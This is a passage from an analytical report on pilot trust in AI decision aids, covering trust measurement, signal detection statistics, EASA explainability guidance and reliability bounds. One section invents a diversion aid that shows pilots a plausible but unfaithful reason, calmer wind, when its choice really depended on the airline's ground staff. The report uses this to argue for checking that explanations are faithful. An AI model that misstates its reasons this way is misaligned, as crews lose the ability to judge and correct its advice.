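Response time is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Accepting a recommendation quickly suggests trust, but so does reacting slowly to a failure, because the pilot may have stopped watching. The review *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* describes an experiment in which commercial pilots faced a cyberattack on their aircraft. The attack weakened their trust in the system and led to more wrong decisions, but it did not delay their responses to alarms, so response times alone would not have revealed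 either change.

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that people can make the same decision to rely on a system whether their trust is high or low, so it helps to combine measures. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University answered questions about their trust in GPS before flying a simulated Cessna 172 through three scenarios with false GPS signals. Researchers observed their reaction times and decisions during the flights, and the pilots rated their workload afterwards. The researchers could then compare each pilot's stated trust with their actions when GPS was wrong, and check whether slow responses coincided with a heavy workload.

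### Eye tracking and physiological measures

An eye tracker records where a pilot looks without interrupting the flight. Researchers generally interpret frequent or long looks at an automated system's display as a sign of low trust. The 2021 review found only one aviation study that used eye tracking to measure trust, the cyberattack experiment.

Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that pilots can look at an indication without taking it in, and can know about something they have not looked at, perhaps because a colleague has called it out. Transparency makes eye-tracking data even harder to interpret. If designers add an explanation to a display, pilots will probably look at the display for longer because there is more to read, whether or not their trust changes.

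Physiological measures include heart rate, brain activity and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Researchers usually reason that people feel less stress when working with a system they trust. But an engine failure would raise most pilots' heart rates whether or not they trusted the diversion aid. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart rate variability as a main measure of trust. They consider brain recordings more promising but still exploratory.

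Other researchers combine several signals in a statistical model. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* covers bodily signals along with behaviour such as gaze and button clicks, with the aim of estimating trust without repeated surveys. Researchers must first train such a model on some other record of trust, and if that record is a questionnaire, the model's estimates will have the same faults.

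### Telling right advice from wrong

None of these measures separates a pilot who can spot wrong recommendations from one who is reluctant to accept any. Researchers can tell the two apart using signal detection theory if they know which recommendations were right. Accepting a right recommendation is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is the same as the misuse rate.

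The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the pilot some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The pilot accepts every recommendation that seems sounder than some threshold. Two numbers then describe the pilot:

- *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the pilot tells right advice from wrong, and zero means not at all.
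- *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means that the pilot leans towards accepting advice, and a positive value means leaning towards rejecting it.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1:

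*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The table applies these formulas to the three pilots who received the same 100 diversion recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong.

| | Pilot A | Pilot B | Pilot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90/90 = 1 | 85/90 = 0.944 | 60/90 = 0.667 |
| False alarm rate | 10/10 = 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| *z*(*H*) | infinite | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| *z*(*F*) | infinite | −0.84 | −1.28 |
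| *d′* | undefined | 2.43 | 1.71 |
| *c* | no finite value | −0.38 | +0.43 |

Pilot C accepts fewer wrong recommendations than Pilot B only because C is more cautious. If Pilot B kept the same *d′* but became as cautious as Pilot C, the formulas predict that B would accept about 79 per cent of the right recommendations and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Pilot C accepts fewer of the right ones (67 per cent) and more of the wrong ones (10 per cent).

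Pilot A's rates of 1 have no finite *z* value. A common correction replaces a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of recommendations used to calculate the rate. Pilot A's rates become 89.5/90 and 9.5/10, which give a *d′* of 0.89 and a *c* of −2.09. The value of *c* correctly shows a very strong tendency to accept. The value of *d′* is misleading, because a pilot who accepts everything has shown no ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. It is above zero only because the correction lowers the rate based on 10 recommendations more than the rate based on 90.

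Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, applied this correction in an experiment with 131 students who received a computer's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to choose. More transparency raised *d′* because participants accepted more of the right advice, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. *d′* needs to be reported with both rates because it doesn't show this difference on its own.

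A *d′* value also depends on the errors the experimenters chose. A recommendation to land at a closed airport is easier to reject than one with a small mistake in the fuel estimate. The measure is therefore best for comparing groups that received the same recommendations.

### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

An average score of 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire might show good calibration if the aid is right 97 per cent of the time, but would probably show overtrust if it is right 60 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need an independent record of how often the aid was right in the conditions the pilot faced. They also need a way to compare the trust score with that record, because a score of 6 does not correspond to any particular accuracy. They can ask pilots to estimate the aid's accuracy as a percentage, as in Skitka's experiment, or vary the accuracy and see whether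 trust changes with it.

There may be too few cases to measure the aid's accuracy precisely. In the earlier example, the aid got 5 of 13 recommendations right in heavy icing. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 14 to 68 per cent, so a pilot who estimated it at 60 per cent would not clearly be wrong.

Some researchers ask people whether their own trust is well calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each thought of an AI system they had used and rated statements about its explanations, its accuracy, their trust in it and their reliance on it. Three of the statements measured "trust calibration", including "I rely on the system appropriately". Rehman did not record which kind of system each person had in mind, so nobody can compare the answers with how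 well the systems performed.

People who trusted their system more were also more confident that their trust was well calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the more confident people reported relying on the system more (0.60). Their confidence may not be justified, because people who trust a system too much may also feel sure that they are right to trust it, as Rehman acknowledges. Pilot A, who accepts every recommendation and sees 90 per cent of them turn out well, could sincerely agree with "I rely on the system appropriately".

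The survey also provides an estimate of how closely perceived explainability is connected to reported reliance. The proposed path runs from explainability through understanding, trust and self-assessed calibration to reliance, with coefficients of 0.349, 0.388, 0.631 and 0.600. Their product is 0.05, so along this path a large difference in perceived explainability went with only a very small difference in reported reliance. Because people answered all the questions at one time, the survey cannot establish what caused what. People may, for example, feel that they understand a system because they already trust it.

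### Surveys of attitudes in aviation

Surveys in aviation have similar limits. Many draw on the technology acceptance model, in which people's attitude to a technology depends on how useful and easy to use they think it is, and that attitude shapes whether they intend to use it. A team at Embry-Riddle applied the model to AI in US commercial aviation and found that people who thought AI more useful sometimes trusted it less.

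A companion paper, *Fostering trust in artificial intelligence in commercial aviation* (Halawi, Miller and Holley, 2024), looked at the trust questions more closely. The researchers recruited aviation professionals in many roles online, largely through LinkedIn. The sample was 310 according to the abstract and 360 according to the method section. Respondents rated eight statements about AI in general, such as "I would trust an AI agent's decision more than a human decision." The average was 3.96 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

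Halawi and colleagues report that this average was significantly below neutral (*p* < 0.001), but the figures are hard to reconcile. For a difference of 0.04 to be that significant with 310 people, the standard deviation of the scores could be no more than about 0.21. The charts show answers ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement, which suggests a much wider spread. It is safer to treat the average as neutral.

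A survey like this can describe respondents' attitudes and suggest differences to investigate, such as the greater scepticism among people with more education. An airline could also use it to identify possible staff resistance to a new product. But volunteers from LinkedIn may not represent the industry, and respondents asked about "AI" may be thinking of anything from chatbots to maintenance software. The survey cannot show whether pilots trust a particular flight-deck system, whether that trust is justified, or whether they would reject a wrong recommendation from it.

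### Why pilots are hard to study

Observing pilots with a working system would answer these questions better, but experimenters can rarely get many pilots. Suppose a new display cuts the share of pilots who accept a wrong diversion from 80 to 50 per cent. An experimenter tests ten pilots with the display and ten without it, giving each one wrong recommendation. Even if the results match those percentages exactly, with five pilots accepting the recommendation with the display and eight without it, Fisher's exact test gives a *p* value of about 0.35, so the difference could easily be chance. The experimenter would need roughly 40 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent probability of detecting an improvement this large.

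Showing each pilot more wrong recommendations would make the estimate of *d′* more precise, but a good aid produces few of them. If an aid is right 98 per cent of the time, a pilot has to see 500 recommendations, on average, to get ten wrong ones. At three an hour, that would take about 167 hours in a simulator. Even with ten wrong recommendations, a single response can change *d′* noticeably. Pilot B accepted two of the ten and had a *d′* of 2.43. Accepting three would have lowered it to 2.12, and accepting only one would have raised it to 2.87.

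Experimenters therefore often use a less accurate aid. Tatasciore and colleagues used one that was wrong on a quarter of trials, partly to collect enough data on errors, and told participants after each trial whether the advice had been right. People who see errors that often have good reason to keep checking, whereas a pilot whose aid has been right for months may have stopped, so the experiment could underestimate misuse in service. Rare errors are more realistic, but the first one may make a pilot suspicious, and responses to later errors would then not show how pilots react to an unexpected one.

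Simulators also remove the danger. Trust involves vulnerability, and Kohn and colleagues regard it as effectively meaningless when nothing bad can happen. They also report that people rely more on themselves when the risk is high. Pilots might therefore accept a doubtful recommendation in a simulator that they would reject in an aircraft. They could also be more suspicious in a simulator, because they go there to practise emergencies and may expect something to fail. Researchers can offer bonuses for good performance, but losing a bonus is a weak substitute for physical danger.

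Desktop tasks provide many decisions from many people, usually students, while realistic simulations use pilots but provide only a few decisions from a small number of them. A result that appears in both settings is more convincing than one that appears in only one.

### What a study should report

To show that openness improved reliance, a study should report at least the following:

- what each group saw and knew about the system, with openness as the only planned difference between them
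- how often the system was right, overall and in the conditions where it was weak, and how the researchers determined this
- how many right and wrong recommendations each participant received, and what share of each they accepted
- how well participants decided without the system, and how good their final decisions were with it
- how much trust participants expressed, separately from their behaviour, with the exact questions and when they answered them
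- who took part, what they stood to lose, and how much time and other work they had

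## What transparency means and for whom

An airline might call its diversion aid transparent because the display gives reasons for each recommendation, because the maker has given its test results to the regulator, or because anyone can download the code. Each of these can be true without the others, and they matter to different people. During an engine failure, only the reasons on the display would directly help the crew.

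### Operational, development and public openness

**Operational transparency** is what the system shows the pilot in flight, including its limits as well as the reasons for its output. For example, the diversion aid could warn the crew when the flight leaves the operational domain, the conditions the designers intended the system for.

**Development transparency** is what the makers disclose about how they built and tested the system, what they have changed since, and which failures they know about. How much they disclose usually depends on the audience. A maker might give the regulator everything, the airline a summary and the public nothing, so calling a system's development transparent means little without specifying to whom.

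**Public openness** means anyone can see some of this material, such as the source code, the trained model, the data or incident reports. Outsiders can then look for faults that the maker and the regulator missed. Incident reports would probably be the most directly useful to pilots, because they describe flights and require no programming knowledge.

Other writers use the word more narrowly or more broadly. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition from the US National Academies, "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system", which covers only operational transparency. In EASA's 2026 conference paper, transparency includes whatever users, organisations and authorities need to know about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. Two studies could therefore both report that "transparency" raised trust, even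 though one added a graph to a display and the other handed out a summary of test results.

### EASA's definition and the four groups

EASA mostly writes about explainability. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, non-binding guidance from March 2024, defines this as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation is the information itself. Showing more data does not necessarily satisfy this definition. A printout of the diversion aid's numerical weights would be reliable but incomprehensible, and a clear paragraph that appeared after the aircraft had turned would be too late.

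EASA names four groups who need explanations. It gives one list of needs for flight crews and other users, and a combined list for the remaining groups. The table assigns each need to the group it fits best, with an example from the diversion aid.

| Group | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as software engineers and data scientists | To link inputs to outputs, and to find bias, errors and conditions in which the model performs poorly | Discovering that the model overestimates remaining fuel in heavy icing |
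| Certifiers, such as EASA and national authorities | Evidence for approval and continuing oversight | Test results for icing, and the number of icing flights in the training data |
| Operational users, such as pilots and controllers | To anticipate the system's behaviour, understand its actions and build trust in it | Knowing before the turn that the fuel estimate may be too high |
| Investigators and maintenance staff | To establish what the system did in service | A recording of the inputs, the recommendation and the crew's response |

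Developers, certifiers and investigators all want detail about the system's inner workings, so EASA groups their needs under "development and post-operational explainability". Pilots need "operational explainability", which is information they can use while doing their job. EASA's examples don't include airline instructors, although someone has to turn the developers' discovery about icing into advice that a pilot can remember.

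*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) counts three types instead of two, treating post-operational explainability as a separate type. The separation is practical because developers can rerun their tests at any time, while an investigator depends on what the aircraft recorded during the flight. EASA wants the recording to start no later than the system does, and to capture enough information to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with the crew. On an aircraft, the memory must also be able to survive a crash. Airlines could use such recordings to monitor how crews use the system, and manufacturers could use them to check whether conditions in service have drifted from those they designed for.

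The proposed Issue 03 of June 2026 extends EASA's guidance to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. It seems to keep the existing main terms, since *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, describes the same division between operational and development explainability. The detailed objectives discussed below come from Issue 02.

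### What EASA wants pilots to be shown

The need for explanations depends on what the system does. At EASA's Level 1, a person makes every decision. Level 1A systems improve what the person perceives, and Level 1B systems help the person choose. EASA considers the existing rules on flight-deck design sufficient for 1A systems, such as a visual traffic detector, which is a fair description of PilotEye. It calls for specific explanations from 1B systems, such as an assistant that suggests the best diversion.

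EASA lists five attributes of a good operational explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction (how much detail it contains), timeliness and validity. An explanation is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests that it might cover:

- the goal of the recommendation
- the assumptions and context used in training
- the system's usual way of reasoning, including the weight of each factor
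- the features of the present situation that the system took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

A crew dealing with a failed engine could not absorb all six. EASA accepts that a long explanation takes up attention and that a very short one may not be understood, and asks designers to weigh the urgency of the situation against the pilot's expertise. It also asks them to consider the pilot's general trust in the system, because a pilot who trusts it may accept less detail. This last suggestion could work against appropriate reliance, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would get the least information about its weaknesses. That pilot would also be the most likely to accept the farther airport in the icing case.

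When the explanation should come depends on what the crew can still do. If a system can lower the landing gear, for instance, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency the explanation may have to wait until after the action. That might be acceptable for an automatic manoeuvre with no time for discussion, but it would be no use for a diversion, where the crew needs to see the fuel estimate before committing to the farther airport. EASA also wants pilots to be able to ask for more detail, so the aid could show one line at first and the fuel calculation on request.

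### Latent explainability

Pilots can receive some explanations long before a flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for knowledge gained in training that helps a pilot interpret the system's behaviour later. The pilot uses this knowledge to explain a recommendation, and the display may show only the recommendation itself. EASA suggests that pilots could also learn beforehand about any changes an airline makes to adapt a system to its own operations.

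An instructor might, for example, warn pilots that the diversion aid's fuel estimate can be unreliable in heavy icing. A captain who remembers this can treat the same recommendation differently depending on whether there is heavy icing. Remembering the warning takes seconds, and the captain can prepare for the problem before the aid recommends anything.

Latent explainability brings development transparency into the cockpit, because pilots rely on their training, and instructors can teach only what the maker has found out and disclosed. It also depends on what pilots remember, which can be out of date. If the maker retrains the model and fixes the fuel estimate, a captain who learned about the old version may reject good advice. Pilots can also get the explanation wrong, because they work it out for themselves. A captain who knows only that the aid is "weak in icing" might distrust its weather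 comparison, even though that feature works well.

### The agent transparency model

Many designers of operational displays use a model of agent transparency that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). An agent here is a system that pursues goals with some independence, such as a robot. The model builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen next. According to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), the model also draws on Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose).

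The model has three levels, which are unrelated to EASA's levels of AI. Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise them as the agent's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projection of future outcomes. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) adds that the second level includes the limitations the agent takes into account, and that the third includes the chance of failure and the uncertainty of the prediction. The table applies the levels to the diversion aid on the icing night, using invented figures.

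| Level | What it covers | What the display might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose and intended action | Goal: land at the nearest suitable airport. Recommendation: the farther airport, 40 minutes away |
| 2 | Reasoning | Gusts at the nearer airport are close to the limit. Fuel on board is 2,800 kg, and the estimate assumes a burn of 2,400 kg an hour |
| 3 | Projected outcome | Landing in 40 minutes with 1,200 kg of fuel, plus or minus 100 kg |

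Suppose the crew must land with at least 1,000 kg. The projected outcome looks acceptable, but it comes from the model that overestimates fuel in icing. The 100 kg margin may be wrong for the same reason, if the engineers derived it from data with few icing flights. The crew can check the reasoning, however. If their instruments show the engine burning 3,000 kg an hour, they will use 2,000 kg in 40 minutes and land with 800 kg. A display with only the first and third levels would look more complete than one with only the first two, but would make this error harder to find.

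Designers usually combine the levels. Tatasciore and colleagues compared a display that roughly matched the first level with one that covered all three. Experiments like this can show whether the extra information helps. The model itself is a way to organise a display, and it does not predict how much any level will improve decisions.

J. B. Lyons proposed a different framework in 2013, which sorts information by subject. As *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes it, a system can be transparent about its purpose, task, analysis and environment, its model of the human operator, and the division of work between them. The last two would matter more if the diversion aid could fly the new route, because the crew would then need to know whether the system or the pilot was expected to set up the approach.

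Both frameworks deal with what the system shows during the task. A display could show all of this without revealing that the training data contained few icing flights. EASA's list comes closer to covering such gaps because it includes the assumptions and context used in training.

### Interpretability, auditability and open source

A model is **interpretable**, in the most common sense, if a person can follow how it actually works. A short list of rules, such as "reject any airport where the gusts exceed the limit", is interpretable. People can't follow how a large neural network works in this way, but engineers can add a separate method that explains its outputs. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), which studies tools that propose instructions for aircraft, instead uses "explainability" for how an agent makes a decision and "interpretability" for why.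 An interpretable model can still be opaque to the pilot if the maker keeps the rules secret or the display doesn't show them.

A system is **auditable** if authorised people can examine its records and test whether it behaved as its makers claim. It need not be interpretable, because investigators who have a frozen model and a recording of its inputs can run it again to get the same recommendation, then change one input at a time to see what mattered. The records and tests don't have to be public, and the pilot may never see the results.

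**Open-source** software comes with published code and a licence that allows others to use and change it. The code reveals much less about a neural network than about conventional software, because most of the network's behaviour comes from its trained weights. If a maker published the code but withheld the weights and the data, outsiders could not reproduce the system's recommendations.

### Three diversion aids

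Three invented products show how these properties come apart. All of them overestimate fuel in heavy icing.

The first maker publishes its code, weights and training data, but its display shows only the name of an airport. A university researcher could count the icing flights in the training data, run the model on simulated ones and find the fault, but nobody has a duty to do this. The crew benefits if the maker then corrects the model or the airline adds a warning to its pilot training. Until then, the crew has no reason to doubt the airport shown on the display.

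The second aid explains every recommendation in fluent sentences, but its maker keeps the training data secret, even from the regulator. On the icing night, the display lists calm wind, a long runway and sufficient fuel for the farther airport. The wind and runway information is correct, but the fuel estimate is wrong. Without the data, a regulator can still test the aid but knows less about which conditions to test, and an instructor has no warning to pass on. The crew might even be worse off than with the silent display if they take a clear explanation as evidence that the fuel estimate is sound.

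The third maker gives the certifier its complete files and the pilot a single page. Whether the page is enough for the pilot depends on what it contains. A description of the network's layers and high accuracy would be useless in an emergency. An instruction such as "On one engine in icing, do not use the fuel estimate; calculate fuel from the actual burn" would help the crew more than the published data or the fluent sentences. The pilot can follow this instruction without the certifier's files, but relies on the certifier to have read them carefully and on the maker to revise the page whenever the model changes.

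### Explanations that are clear but false

The fluent aid's explanation contained a wrong fuel figure. An explanation can also mislead when all its facts are correct, if it misstates why the system made the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depended on.

Consider a version of the diversion aid that learned from records of past diversions, in which crews often chose airports where their airline had ground staff. It adds up points for and against the farther airport, and recommends it if the total is above zero:

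| Factor | Points for the farther airport |
|---|---|
| The airline has staff there | +6 |
| The runway is longer | +2 |
| The wind is calmer | +1 |
| The flight is longer | −4 |
| **Total** | **+5** |

A separate program writes the explanation, choosing from reasons that pilots find convincing. The display reads "Farther airport recommended because of calmer wind." The wind there is calmer, and any pilot would understand the sentence, but the recommendation depended on the airline having staff at the farther airport. Without the staff, the total would be −1 and the aid would recommend the nearer airport. If the wind were the same at both airports, the total would be +4 and the recommendation would not change.

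An aid might recommend a diversion for the airline's convenience but display wind as the reason. The captain might then accept a diversion they would have rejected had they known the real reason. The false explanation also misleads the captain about how the aid behaves. If a controller reports that the gusts at the nearer airport have died down, the captain will expect the recommendation to change. When it does not, the captain may conclude that the aid has newer weather data and keep flying away from a suitable runway.

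When a system adds up points, the fault is easy to find. In a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, so engineers have to estimate which inputs mattered. In local approximation, one method EASA mentions, they run the model many times with slightly different inputs and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula may describe small changes well but large ones badly. For example, it might correctly show that one knot less wind makes no difference, but not that 15 knots less would reverse the recommendation. EASA allows makers to use the same methods to explain a system to developers and to pilots, so a flight display could show an engineer's rough approximation as the reason for a diversion.

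A faithful explanation can describe a bad calculation, and is often most useful when it does. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a computer adviser recommended which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission and was wrong on 20 per cent of trials. When it left out a factor such as rain, the factor's symbol was missing from the more detailed display. When it miscalculated an effect, the display showed the wrong number. Participants could therefore find the error by comparing the display with the map. On some other trials the adviser made an error too small to affect its choice, so that participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake. The experimenters could guarantee that the display was faithful because they had written both the calculation and its errors, but the maker of a neural network cannot guarantee this.

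EASA requires makers to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the pilot's task. Its test of relevance explains why, since a pilot cannot use an explanation to judge a recommendation if the explanation is about something else. EASA's definition also includes reliable information on how the system produces its results. But the requirement is only one sentence long, and Issue 02 does not suggest how a maker might meet it, though it does so for most of the other attributes.

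*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) offers one answer from air traffic control. Controllers traditionally note their plan for each flight on a paper strip, and the project can turn an AI system's plans into similar strips for people to assess. The project team expects to establish the validity of these explanations through human assessments of how competently the system plans. This is reasonable for the plan itself, because an assessor can check whether the system does what is on the strip, but weaker for the reasons behind the plan. An experienced assessor could approve both the farther airport and the explanation about the wind with no way of knowing that the recommendation depended on ground staff.

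To check the reasons an AI system displays, its maker could collect cases where the display shows wind as the deciding factor, change only the wind, and count how often the recommendation changes. If it rarely changes, pilots should not see that explanation, even if it sounds sensible.

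## The argument that openness leads to appropriate trust

Manufacturers, regulators and pilots' associations often recommend openness without setting out why it should help pilots rely on AI well. The argument seems to need five premises:

1. Pilots cannot learn how reliable a system is from their own experience alone.
2. Information about the system's reasoning and development predicts where it will fail.
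3. Pilots can obtain, understand and assess that information.
4. Pilots who have the information adjust their trust in the right direction.
5. Their reliance follows their trust.

The first premise explains why pilots need information, and the next three explain how it leads to appropriate trust. The fifth extends the argument from trust to behaviour. The "right direction" in premise 4 can mean less trust as well as more. A company that only wanted pilots to trust its product more would instead need the premise that information raises trust whatever it reveals.

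Premise 5 fails at least some of the time. Skitka's students and the pilots in the simulated engine fire relied on automation more than their stated beliefs warranted. But openness can improve reliance without changing trust. If an instructor turns the information about icing into a procedure, such as calculating fuel from the actual burn, a crew can follow the procedure whatever they think of the aid.

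### Why a pilot's own experience is not enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time a pilot uses it, independently of other uses. The probability of no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

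Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical researchers who have found no side effects in a trial of more than 30 people. If none of 1,500 patients had a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as one patient in 500.

The same bound applies to flight hours if failures occur at a constant rate. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a pilot would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which would take 333 years at 900 hours a year. The eight experienced pilots interviewed by Zhang, Storath and colleagues in *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023) had flown 10,279 hours on average. A pilot who had used a system for that long without a failure could conclude only that it fails less than once in about 3,400 hours. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the pilot would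 then need about 474,000 hours instead of 300,000.

For a diversion aid, the number of diversions matters more than the number of hours. One of the eight pilots recalled four or five diversions in twelve years. Five correct recommendations are too few for the approximation, so the exact bound on the aid's error rate is needed, and it is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent. Showing that the aid is wrong less than one time in ten would take 29 correct recommendations in a row, or about 70 years at that pilot's rate.

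Pilots also have to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before concluding anything from their absence. A crew that follows the aid to the farther airport and lands with less fuel than expected may still count the flight as a success, and will never know how landing at the nearer airport would have gone.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time *t*₀. If failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, the probability that the program will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another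 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent.

An observer who already has good reason to think the program reliable can be more optimistic, but most of the confidence then comes from that reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who can test the program for only a thousand hours wants to show that it has an even chance of running for a million. To conclude this, the observer has to believe the million-hour figure more or less from the start.

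Both calculations hold only if conditions stay the same. A thousand correct recommendations on summer flights put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the aid's error rate in summer. They are not evidence of how it performs on one engine in heavy icing, where the aid in the earlier example got 8 of 13 recommendations wrong. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. They also warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault. Pilots therefore can't simply carry over the old record when their aid receives a retrained model.

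Pilots as a group gather evidence much faster than any one pilot can. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet reaches 300,000 hours in one year. An individual pilot benefits only if somebody collects reports of failures and shares them, which is a form of openness. Even a large fleet flies too few hours to measure the rarest failures. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 1,000 years without such a failure to show that a system met it.

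Experience is more useful with systems that fail often. If an aid is wrong one time in ten, a pilot has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in 29 uses. Air traffic controllers who see false conflict alerts every day can learn from experience. Premise 1 is most convincing for systems that rarely fail, and pilots are also likely to trust those systems most after a long period without errors.

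### The pilots' associations' case

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) criticise regulators' interest in creating trust in AI, and say that fostering it "as a branding exercise" would make systems less safe. They argue that trust should instead result from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training. In their view, pilots should trust each system only as far as is justified by an accurate understanding of how it works and what its limits are, and should challenge its outputs when necessary.

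The associations want a flight-deck system to offer options, never a single fixed answer. It should show how it selected the options and its confidence level for each. The pilot should choose among them or reject them all, and be able to override any automation that acts on the system's output. It should also be possible to reconstruct exactly what the system showed the crew.

One of their reasons is close to the first two premises. Outside its operational domain (the conditions it was designed for), an AI system may stop responding or suggest a made-up solution without making this clear to the user. A pilot who sees only the suggestion may be unable to tell that the system has left its domain, and may never have seen it do so before.

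Their position on "black box" systems is harder to apply. They consider AI unsuitable for aircraft and safety systems if people cannot understand or trace its inputs, processing and decision-making. A strict reading would exclude most neural networks, including the one in PilotEye. A looser reading would require makers to record inputs and outputs, test the system thoroughly and state its limits, which is possible for a neural network. They don't say which they mean, although the difference would greatly affect what airlines could buy.

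ECA and IFALPA also say that the goal is calibrated trust, but a few sentences later they describe transparency as important "to strengthen this trust". These aims conflict when a system is worse than pilots think, because transparency should then weaken their trust in it.

The paper states professional opinion and presents no experiments. The associations also oppose replacing pilots and want pilots to receive collective compensation for the commercial use of their data. These interests give them a reason to set demanding requirements for AI systems, but don't show that the requirements are wrong. Pilots also have the most direct interest in whether the systems work.

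### Whether the information predicts failures

Information about an AI system can show pilots a weakness they have never encountered. Zhang and colleagues describe the case of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378, whose landing gear did not fully retract after take-off from Crete, which increased its fuel consumption. The captain could have landed at Zagreb but tried to reach Vienna, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. On such a flight, even a pilot without years of experience would have reason to doubt a diversion aid's fuel estimate if they knew it assumed a retracted landing gear.

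Information about good development practice is much less helpful. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had met a very demanding reliability target on all *n* of its previous projects. For someone with no other evidence, the probability that the next project will also meet the target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes out of eight. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because new projects differ from old ones and few companies had measured their past success in this way.

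Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found still little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was accurate. Littlewood and Strigini called for a collective effort to gather evidence and for ways to counter commercial incentives for secrecy.

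Premise 2 is therefore more plausible when makers disclose specific limits than when they offer general assurances. A pilot who reads "trained on few flights in icing" knows when to be careful, while "developed to the highest standards" applies equally to every recommendation. But makers can disclose only the limits they have found, and a captain who reads a list of three known weaknesses may assume the aid is otherwise sound.

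Disclosure can also make information less accurate. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. O'Neill observed that people who know their words will become public may shade the truth or write bland reports. An engineer who expects competitors and journalists to read a test report might describe the icing problem more vaguely than in an internal memo.

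Nguyen adds that publicity can change what experts do as well as what they write. Charity Navigator, a US organisation that rates charities, long judged them largely by how little they spent on their own administration. This pushed charities to cut staff and facilities they needed for their work, though the measure looked sensible to donors. Something similar could happen if makers of diversion aids competed on a published figure for average accuracy. They could raise the figure fastest by improving performance on common flights, and would gain almost nothing by fixing the rare icing case.

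Part of the answer is to disclose different things to different people. Nguyen separates transparency aimed at other experts from transparency aimed at the public, and finds the public kind the most intrusive. Airlines already do this with flight data monitoring, which records how crews fly. ECA and IFALPA say pilots consent to it on condition that the data stay confidential and are used only for safety. A regulator could protect candid engineering reports in the same way while requiring makers to publish the limits pilots need to know. Nguyen expects such compromises to reduce the harm but not remove it.

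### Information that pilots cannot assess

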